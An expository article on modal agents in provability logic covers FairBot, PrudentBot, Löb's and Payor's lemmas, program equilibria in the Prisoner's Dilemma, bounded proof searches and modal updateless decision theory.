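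The values are not very informative if a contradiction has a short proof from the premises, because every statement and its negation then have short proofs too. LaVictoire compared this to a mathematician's ability to imagine mathematics without Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof is very long. It is much harder to imagine mathematics in which a simple sum has a different answer.

The method is only for reasoning about an agent from the outside. An agent that based its decisions on proof length would not be a modal agent, because the box expresses that a proof exists, not how long it is.

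Eisenstat soon found a counterexample to this conjecture too. In the discussion of *a new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat wrote that there was "nothing deep" about the counterexample, because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. A consequence can follow directly from an action and still take a long proof to verify, so proof length is an unreliable guide to what depends on the action.

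## Two agents that reason about each other

The predictor in Newcomb's problem searches for proofs about the agent but has no payoff of its own. Barasz and colleagues studied a game in which both players have payoffs and search for proofs. The older, two-player meaning of "modal agent" comes from their paper.

The game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Each player is a program that receives the other's source code before it chooses.

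R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard found in the 1980s that programs can cooperate in this setting. Their solution, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if and only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects if the code differs even slightly. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other.

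### The two-player definition

Write X(Z) for the sentence "X cooperates with Z". A program X is a modal agent of rank 0 if there is a fully modalized formula φ(p) such that, for every opponent Z,

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)).

So X's action depends only on what PA proves about Z's action towards X. A modal agent of higher rank can also consider how Z treats certain other players Y₁, …, Yₙ:

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

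These test opponents must be modal agents of lower rank than X. Otherwise X could test its opponents against Y while Y tested its opponents against X, and the definitions might refer to each other without end.

φ contains variables, so an agent's action depends on whom it meets, whereas Fallenstein's closed formulas fix the action. When two modal agents meet, we first work out their matches against the lower-ranked test opponents. The fixed point theorem then gives a closed formula for each agent's action, which we can evaluate level by level.

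Modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they act the same way towards everyone. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it defects against a copy of itself that differs only in formatting.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

| Agent | Cooperates with Z exactly if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □Z(FairBot) | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)) | 1 |

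FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues call an agent *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable because they cooperate only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with them, and PA is sound.

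The next table shows the actions level by level, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Level | FairBot and FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot and FairBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both C | C | both C | C |
| 1 | both C | D | both C | C |
| 2 | both C | D | both C | D |
| 3 | both C | D | both C | D |

Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □⊥, which is false, so FairBot defects. PA+1 proves ¬□⊥, and therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which is what PrudentBot's second test requires. PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate for the same reason two FairBots do. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first test always succeeds, but its second becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is false, so PrudentBot defects. PrudentBot's own formula against DefectBot is also □⊥, so it passes its own second test and cooperates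 with itself.

The row player's payoffs in reality are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that defecting against a player that cooperates with everyone need not be unkind. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so formally it "cooperates" unconditionally. Nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the virus.

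An agent that cooperates with FairBot but not with CooperateBot needs a test opponent. Suppose that X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, and it proves that CooperateBot does too. The opponent's action toward X is the only input to X's formula, so X provably cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

### What Löb's theorem contributes

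Let a and b be the actions of two FairBots written by different people:

a ↔ □b

b ↔ □a

If PA proves a ∧ b, it proves each half, so both agents cooperate. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA ⊢ □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ a ∧ b. Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The proof uses only the two equivalences and doesn't compare the programs' code, so a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one specified in recursion theory.

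Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection looks equally coherent at first, since each player would still be doing what the other does. The outcome depends on FairBot defecting unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. A more trusting player cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. For two such players the definitions are a ↔ ¬□¬b and b ↔ ¬□¬a. At level 0 every boxed formula holds, so both defect. This makes their defection "provable" at level 1, so they defect there too, and likewise at every higher level. By the same theorem, the two trusting players provably defect against each other.

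The two FairBots don't have to use the same axioms. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with one that searches in PA+□⊥, although these theories contradict each other, because PA alone proves that both cooperate. But the second FairBot can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates exactly if PA is inconsistent actually defects, but PA+□⊥ proves that it cooperates, so the second FairBot cooperates with it.

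### The theory in PrudentBot's second test

PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger theory than its first. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would cooperate with a copy of itself only if PA proved that the copy defects against DefectBot. This requires proving ¬□⊥ in PA, which is impossible if PA is consistent, so PrudentBot would defect against itself.

PA+1 is the weakest theory on the list that works, and Barasz and colleagues remark that a much stronger one would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents at no risk. The FairBot that searches in PA+1 is an example. Against DefectBot its formula is □□⊥, and PA+1 can't prove that this is false. The match with PrudentBot goes as follows:

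| Level | PrudentBot | FairBot searching in PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | D | C |
| 3 | D | D |
| 4 | D | D |

If PrudentBot ran its second test in PA+2, both agents would cooperate at every level. Without that change, PrudentBot gets 1 here while an ordinary FairBot would get 2, so Arbital's article on modal combat is wrong to say that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot.

### Why there is no best modal agent

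No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. That opponent has to recognise X's code, which modal agents can't do, so this argument doesn't rule out a best program among modal agents. However, Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to one.

Modal agents can still reward and punish one another for what they do elsewhere. TrollBot cooperates with Z exactly if PA proves that Z cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1. (Arbital leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It doesn't, because its formula is □□⊥.)

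More generally, if two modal agents X and Y ever act differently against the same opponent, some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. Suppose X cooperates with an opponent W and Y defects. The actions of X and Y against W are closed formulas, so from some level n on their truth values no longer change. An agent that cooperates with Z exactly if PA+n proves that Z cooperates with W therefore cooperates with X and defects against Y. If instead Y cooperates with W and X defects, the agent cooperates with Z exactly if PA+n proves that Z defects against W. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other against all opponents.

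Another obstacle is that modal opponents can't detect some weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with Z exactly if PA proves that Z cooperates with *FairBot*. Its formula is the same as FairBot's, so every modal agent treats the two alike and none can exploit JustBot. But a program that cooperates only if its opponent's source code is FairBot's gets a payoff of 3 by defecting against JustBot.

The third obstacle is that some opponents take too long to cooperate. For each number K, let WaitFairBot be defined by

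W(Z) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Z(W)).

Any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with W if K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues left out their proof because it had grown too long, but a proof using levels takes only a few lines. W defects against everyone at levels 0 to K, so at these levels X acts towards W as it does towards DefectBot. If K is large enough, X has settled on defecting by level K. This is the first level that counts in W's proof search, so the search fails at level K + 1 and every later level, and W therefore never cooperates.

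A later comment on Arbital's article concludes that there is probably no "deeply useful" form of optimality in this setting. The problem can be worse in other games, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins otherwise. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that whatever random mixture of modal agents one player uses, the other has a reply that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, but the modal version has none.

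### FairBot as a decision problem

From one player's point of view, the opponent is part of the universe. Let a₁ mean that our agent cooperates. FairBot cooperates if and only if □a₁ holds, the same condition under which the proof-searching predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the closed box. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore have the same formulas as $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in Newcomb's problem, and modal UDT fails in the same way. It gets at most 1 against FairBot, while an agent that always cooperates gets 2, the most any agent can get against FairBot.

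Commenters noticed the connection in *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid*, a forum discussion of a related problem. One suggested that a predictor looking only for a proof of one-boxing would solve the problem just as FairBot does. Another replied that a UDT agent would still take both boxes, and that FairBot's kind of cooperation requires the agent to look for proofs on one side only as well. The agent a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → □a₁), which won the million earlier, does this and gets 2 from FairBot.

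PrudentBot fits this pattern less neatly because its second test concerns what the agent does against DefectBot, which is a different decision problem with a different action. A modal decision problem can refer only to the action taken in that problem, so playing against PrudentBot is a single decision problem only if we first fix the agent's decision theory.

Two modal UDT agents can also play each other. If they search in the same order, PA proves that they act alike. The payoffs 3 and 0 are then impossible, and both agents cooperate, for the same reason that modal UDT takes only the closed box when the predictor runs a copy of it. But suppose that agent A tries cooperation first and agent B tries defection first:

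| Level | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | D | C | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and up | default | default | depends | depends |

After four levels, each action has given each agent two different payoffs, so neither agent can prove anything useful and both take their default actions. If the default is to defect, they get 1 each. FairBot cooperates with any rewritten version of itself, but modal UDT can lose another modal UDT agent's cooperation when what looks like a tie-breaking rule changes.

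### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. His lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it can verify that it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it can verify its own trustworthiness.

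1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. Properties 1 and 2 of the box give PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
3. With the assumption, this becomes PA ⊢ □x → x.
4. Property 1 gives PA ⊢ □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, PA ⊢ x.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, an earlier post by Critch, puts the new proof at about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. The new proof needs neither the diagonal lemma nor property 3, □φ → □□φ. It therefore works in every normal modal logic (any modal logic whose box has the first two properties), as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes.

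A comment on Critch's earlier post proves the lemma with possible worlds, and the argument also works with levels. Suppose x fails at some level. By the assumption, □(□x → x) fails there too, so at some lower level □x holds and x fails. Since x fails at this lower level, the same reasoning gives an even lower level where x fails, which contradicts □x.

The post applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system extending PA. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □E mean that all three systems prove E. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. So if all three systems prove □E → E, then all three agents cooperate. This is the lemma's assumption with E for x, so all three provably cooperate.

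A consistent theory of this kind never proves that a sentence is unprovable. This answers one reader's worry that □E → E would also follow from a proof that E has no proof, so the agents would cooperate if they discovered that there was no argument for cooperation.

How different is the resulting agent from FairBot? The two-player version is a ↔ □(□a → b), where b is the opponent's cooperation. Another comment shows that in GL it is the same agent:

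- The formula for a begins with a box, so a implies □a, and then □□a by property 3. Together with □(□a → b), this gives □b.
- Conversely, □b implies □(□a → b), which is a.

So a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's definition. Payor's lemma shortens the proof of cooperation without adding a new kind of cooperator, at least when the box means provability.

The hope is that Payor's lemma will carry over to agents that use probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains that Löb's theorem does not, because an agent can be confident that its belief about x is accurate without being confident of x, for instance if it considers x very unlikely. The post also argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because it can depend on exactly how strong each agent's proof system is, even when the agents trust all the systems involved. For example, PrudentBot fails to cooperate with a FairBot that uses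 PA+1. The post tries to turn Payor's lemma into a general decision procedure but does not find one for agents that use probabilities.

### Do different robust programs cooperate with one another?

Several people have proposed programs that cooperate more robustly than CliqueBot. If these programs cooperated only with their own kind, they would just form larger cliques. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) checks whether FairBot, a version of PrudentBot, and two other such programs cooperate with each other.

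One of these, CIMCIC, is due to Critch, Dennis and Russell. The name stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", so its definition is a ↔ □(a → b). Slepnev solved this form in 2014, and the solution is □b. CIMCIC therefore acts exactly like FairBot against modal opponents, although its condition looks easier to satisfy.

The other, Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, runs its opponent instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program as if playing against FairBot and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each may run the other repeatedly, but eventually one call cooperates immediately and the chain of calls ends.

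In Oesterheld's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 4. An opponent that defects against the ε-grounded FairBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. Defecting is therefore no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3.

Let f mean that FairBot cooperates with this program, and g that the program cooperates in return.

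1. By FairBot's definition, PA ⊢ □g → f.
2. The program either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot, so PA ⊢ f → g.
3. Hence PA ⊢ □g → g, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ g. Both cooperate.

CIMCIC needs only a proof of line 2 for itself, so that case doesn't require Löb's theorem. PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. Oesterheld's PrudentBot accepts an opponent if PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot and this FairBot cooperate with each other when θ is at most 0.9. When θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and FairBot cooperates with probability 0.1.

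When θ is at most 1 − ε, every pairing of the four programs results in mutual cooperation. Each pairing is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by switching programs. CliqueBot and each of the four still defect against each other.

Modal UDT does better against the ε-grounded FairBot than against the original. With expected payoffs as outcomes, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1 + 3ε, and neither payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent. In a world without boxes, modal UDT finds the best action using PA alone, so it cooperates when ε is below 2/3. Running the opponent also has a practical advantage. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run the network.

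### FairBot's proof in a paper on multi-agent learning

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses FairBot as part of the theoretical background for a learning method. Agents that learn together usually have to guess one another's strategies from past behaviour, and a neural network's parameters would be little help to another agent that could read them. In this method, each strategy is a readable Python program. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the opponent's program, writes a program in reply, and revises it in response to errors and scores. The two agents take turns updating their programs this way.

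An appendix proves that FairBot cooperates with itself and argues that two FairBots form a Nash equilibrium. Switching to a program that provably cooperates leaves a player's payoff unchanged, and switching to one that defects lowers it. The appendix doesn't consider programs that cooperate although PA can't prove it, but these do worst of all because FairBot defects against them. Lin and colleagues write that this mechanism "effectively establishes" a folk theorem, a general result about which payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. But Oesterheld notes that none of the robust approaches is enough to prove the known folk theorem for programs in games with any number of players.

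The experiments don't test FairBot's kind of cooperation. In three small matrix games, both agents receive the same payoff, so neither has an incentive to defect. The agents quickly found the best outcome in all three. In a harder task, where two agents have to collect food together on a grid, the results varied widely and got worse in the later stages. The final programs for the Climbing Game, one of the matrix games, always choose the same action. A comment in one of them reads "I am matching your cooperation", but the code never checks what the opponent does.

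## What the idealisation leaves out

A FairBot that runs on a real computer must eventually stop searching for proofs. The agents described so far have no such limit, because they use a halting oracle to determine whether a proof of any length exists. They also know the complete program of a deterministic world, choose from finite lists of actions and outcomes, and have no degrees of belief.

The assumption that the lists are finite matters least and is easier to drop than the others. A closed formula can refer to only finitely many outcomes, so the level tables don't cover infinitely many payoffs, and if the payoffs have no maximum, a best-first search has no first outcome to check. But Benson-Tilsen's agents, which play chicken and then compare provable payoffs, allow infinitely many payoffs.

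### Proof searches that stop

According to MIRI, some readers objected to the halting oracles and worried that some results would not carry over to finite computations. Critch (2016) answered them with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which appeared in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019).

Write □[k] φ for "φ has a proof in PA with at most k symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem states that if

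PA ⊢ for all k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that

PA ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

The theorem needs the parameter k because, for a single sentence φ and a fixed k, PA always proves □[k] φ → φ. Either φ has a proof of at most k symbols, in which case PA proves φ, or it has none, which PA can prove by checking every string of up to k symbols. So the assumption would hold for false sentences too. It becomes substantial only when one proof covers all k.

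How fast f has to grow depends on two lengths. Writing down the number k takes about log k symbols. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, verifying in PA that this proof exists takes a longer proof of E(n) symbols. Critch's condition is that f grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. E is at most a polynomial for the usual proof systems, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of symbols at each step. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

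1. By the diagonal lemma there is a formula S(k) with PA ⊢ S(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] S(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. PA can verify that proof in E(g(k)) symbols. Combining the proof, its verification and line 1 gives a proof of p(k), which has at most f(k) symbols if k is large.
3. PA can follow this argument, so with the assumption of the theorem it proves □[g(k)] S(k) → p(k) for all large k.
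4. By line 1, PA therefore proves S(k) for all large k, in one general proof of fixed length.
5. Substituting a particular k into this general proof adds only about log k symbols, so for large k the result has fewer than g(k). This gives □[g(k)] S(k), and line 3 gives p(k).

Take two FairBots written by different people, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other cooperates. Let p(k) be "both cooperate" and let f(k) = k/2. If p(k) has a proof of k/2 symbols, a few more steps prove that each agent cooperates, so for large k both searches succeed and both agents cooperate. By the theorem, the two FairBots cooperate for every k above some threshold. If k symbols are too few to write down the statement that the other agent cooperates, both defect. Like the unbounded FairBot, they are unexploitable for every k.

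Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that the threshold k̂ might be a nonstandard number. PA has models that contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary one, and no first-order axioms can exclude them. If no ordinary number were large enough, no FairBot that anyone could run would find its proof. But k̂ occurs in a sentence that PA proves, so it must be a number one can write down. FairBot also searches ordinary finite strings, whatever models PA has. The objection has some force for a contrived f, if PA proves only that f is large enough from some point on and can't prove this for any particular point. For FairBot, the proof compares k/2 with a power of log k, and PA can settle that comparison.

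Nobody has worked out how large the threshold is. The survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the general question as an open problem: given a k-symbol proof of □P → P, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a search limit that is large enough for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that one exists. As a first step, Levine suggests programming the search in a weak proof system for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

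### Proving that a search fails

Two FairBots need only successful proof searches to cooperate. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot also has to prove that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails, which is why its second test uses PA+1. If proof length is limited, PA can prove every such failure by checking all strings up to the limit, but the number of strings grows exponentially with the limit.

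A shorter proof may exist in some cases, but there is not always one within the original limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Such a proof would make the program cooperate, so its conclusion would be false. The search therefore fails and the program defects, which means the statement that it defects is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

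Some simple matches between players with limited proof lengths are undecided. For example, one player defects if it finds a k-symbol proof that its opponent's code is that of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Otherwise the player cooperates. Against a FairBot with the same limit, it finds no such proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that the player cooperates, which means ruling out a k-symbol proof that FairBot's code is CupodBot's. Since that statement is false, a proof of it would lead to a contradiction within a few steps. FairBot therefore in effect has to show, within k symbols, that PA has no contradiction of about k symbols.

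Any proof that no contradiction can be derived in up to n symbols has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether there is such a proof with about n symbols, so they can't say whether this FairBot cooperates. The unbounded FairBot defects, because its opponent's formula is ¬□⊥, which PA does not prove.

Even when both versions have an answer, the bounded version can be much harder to solve. For FairBot against CupodBot, the unbounded definitions are a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□¬a. Two rows of a level table give a = □⊥ and b = ¬□⊥, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell listed the bounded match as an open problem in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. In their proof system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof yields another proof of the same length. The same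 exchange turns FairBot into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

### Modal UDT with a limit on proofs

Fallenstein wrote in November 2014 that the optimality result she had proved with Easwaran and Soares for bounded proofs was more complicated than the modal version, and that she would post it some other time. The bounded result does not seem to have appeared since, so its exact conditions are not public.

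Part of the modal proof carries over directly. Suppose that the agent has a true axiom stating which outcome each action leads to, and that it abandons each test after n symbols. With this axiom, the conditional from the best action to its outcome has a short proof. Its length depends on n only because the agent's program contains n, which adds about log n symbols. If n is large enough, the agent finds this proof unless an earlier test succeeds, and an earlier success can't lead to a worse outcome because the axioms are true.

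Consistency axioms lose much of their importance if the world also runs on an ordinary computer. PA can then prove what each action leads to by tracing the computation, so longer and longer proofs replace the stronger systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on. In the bounded setting, as Duclaux and colleagues put it, there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". For example, an agent's evil problem defeats that agent, but another agent with a vastly larger proof limit can trace what the first one does and take the other action.

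A limit on proof length also makes spurious proofs more dangerous for agents that act on the first proofs they find. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world that returns 10 for the better action, but only after a long and irrelevant computation. The computation lengthens the natural proof that this action is best, while the spurious proof in favour of the other action stays about as short. A proof searcher can therefore choose the worse action even without a malicious adviser.

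*A model of UDT without proof limits* offers some protection without an oracle. Its agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every action. It then plays chicken, but only with proofs shorter than 10^L, where L is the length of the longest payoff proof it found. If the chicken rule doesn't apply, it takes the action with the best proved payoff.

As under the unlimited rule, the first search can't produce a spurious payoff for an action if the spurious proof and the natural one combine into a proof shorter than 10^L that the agent doesn't take the action. This guarantee no longer holds if the world's irrelevant computation makes the natural proof longer than 10^L. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent searches forever.

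### Opponents known only in part

Modal agents know the world's program completely, including the program of any opponent. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each player a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Their version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the candidates that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α. An opponent can exploit this version, because it may cooperate even when its actual opponent is not one of those candidates.

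They tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma and varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the players' information removes. With α = 0.8 and information about how the programs behave, every equilibrium at 47% is mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reached it. With α = 1, full cooperation requires complete information. (These figures assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit.)

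Information about the opponent's program doesn't help if each player can replace its own program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. Mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium outcome, because a player can switch to defection without the opponent noticing.

### Actions with probability zero

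An agent that is unsure about the world, or about mathematics, would naturally replace proofs with probabilities. It could rate an action a by the probability of each outcome u given a:

P(u | a) = P(u and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take a, the formula divides zero by zero. Using the probability of the material conditional a → u instead doesn't help, because that probability is then 1 for every outcome u, which is the probabilistic form of a spurious counterfactual.

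If we give an action a small probability and let that probability shrink to zero, the action's expected value in the limit depends on why the agent might take it. Suppose the agent takes the ten-dollar bill with probability ε. A fraction s of this probability comes from normal decisions, which yield 10, and the rest from a malfunction, which costs 100 in repairs. The expected value given that the agent takes the ten is 10s − 100(1 − s) = 110s − 100, however small ε is. This is 10 when s = 1 and −1 when s = 0.9. As ε goes to zero, the agent becomes certain in both cases that it won't take the ten, so the limiting probabilities can't determine the value of taking it. An agent that starts with s = 0.9 takes the five-dollar bill and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

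Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, use randomness to make self-reference consistent. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than q, it answers yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. Consider a program that asks whether it returns 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite. The corresponding equation in provability logic, p ↔ ¬p, has no solution, but the oracle can answer yes half the time, so that the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½. Other programs have more than one solution. A program that returns 1 if the oracle answers yes to the same question, and 0 otherwise, can consistently return 1 with probability 0, ½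 or 1, whereas Löb's theorem implies that p is true in the corresponding case, p ↔ □p. With a reflective oracle, therefore, two players that each cooperate if the other is more likely than not to cooperate may end up cooperating or defecting, depending on the oracle.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine explains it as a stock market. Each day the inductor sets a price for every sentence while a slow process proves more theorems, and the prices must keep any polynomial-time trader with bounded risk from making unlimited profits. One example is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below ½". If the price were clearly below ½, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if the price were clearly above ½, they would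 profit by selling. The prices of such sentences therefore approach ½ over time. A logical inductor also comes to assign high probability to PA having no contradiction of up to n symbols, even when the shortest proof is far too long to find, so it can treat a search as likely to fail without proving that it fails. But logical induction doesn't solve the problem of zero probability. Traders who bet on what follows from an action neither win nor lose anything if the agent never takes it, so the market does not correct bad estimates about that action.

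A later theory of bounded agents addresses this by requiring the agent to test, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and to follow those that yield the rewards they predict.

### Is the model worth studying?

One critic, then a graduate student in machine learning, dismissed the early work on modal agents because it studied a decision theory that MIRI had invented and nobody else used. He argued that new results about such a theory are easy to get, and compared the work to his high school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties. Christiano, one of the researchers involved, agreed that modal agents were a toy problem on which one should expect fast progress. But he thought the wider work on updateless decision theory was a clear step forward on an idiosyncratic problem, and that one could reasonably argue that the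 problem mattered.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* criticises purely formal models of agents more generally. It addresses a different problem, in which an agent builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for successors with weaker proof systems. The post argues that a formal language has no connection to the world until something assigns meanings to its symbols, and that no proof within the language can show that those meanings fit. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can make no logical errors and still be wrong about the game. The post therefore recommends that an agent keep its belief in the soundness of its logic outside the logic itself, and test and revise that belief through experience. A commenter replied that this doesn't specify any change to the agent's design. If the belief becomes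 an axiom, the agent gets a stronger system that can prove the old one sound but still can't prove its own soundness.

Modal UDT largely avoids the part of this criticism about trust, because it acts on what it proves without first having to prove that its proofs are reliable. The chess example still applies, because the agent is given the exact program of the world and every guarantee depends on that program being right.

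When a reader asked why AI research should need formal logic at all, LaVictoire replied that MIRI studied deterministic agents in formal systems because it could prove theorems about them. He compared this to looking first under the streetlight. He expected many of the phenomena to survive randomness and limited computation, and cited the bounded version of Löb's theorem as an example. He was right about FairBot, but this is less clear for agents such as PrudentBot, which rely on proofs that other proof searches fail. The bounded version of the result that matters most for modal UDT remains unpublished.

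Researchers outside MIRI have taken up part of the model, the two-player agents. Lin and colleagues used FairBot as theoretical background in 2025. Duclaux and colleagues, several of them at ETH Zürich, checked their results in Lean with about 159,000 lines of code. AI agents wrote most of that code within two months. Duclaux and colleagues also cite a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns that covers the unbounded modal agents of Barasz and colleagues.

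There seems to be no work from 2025 or 2026 that extends modal UDT or modal universes. Research on updateless agents has moved towards probabilities instead. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport ask when an agent will preserve its own properties over time, a question researchers had earlier asked about agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. The paper covers several versions of updateless decision theory, but its agents maximise expected utility and don't search for proofs.
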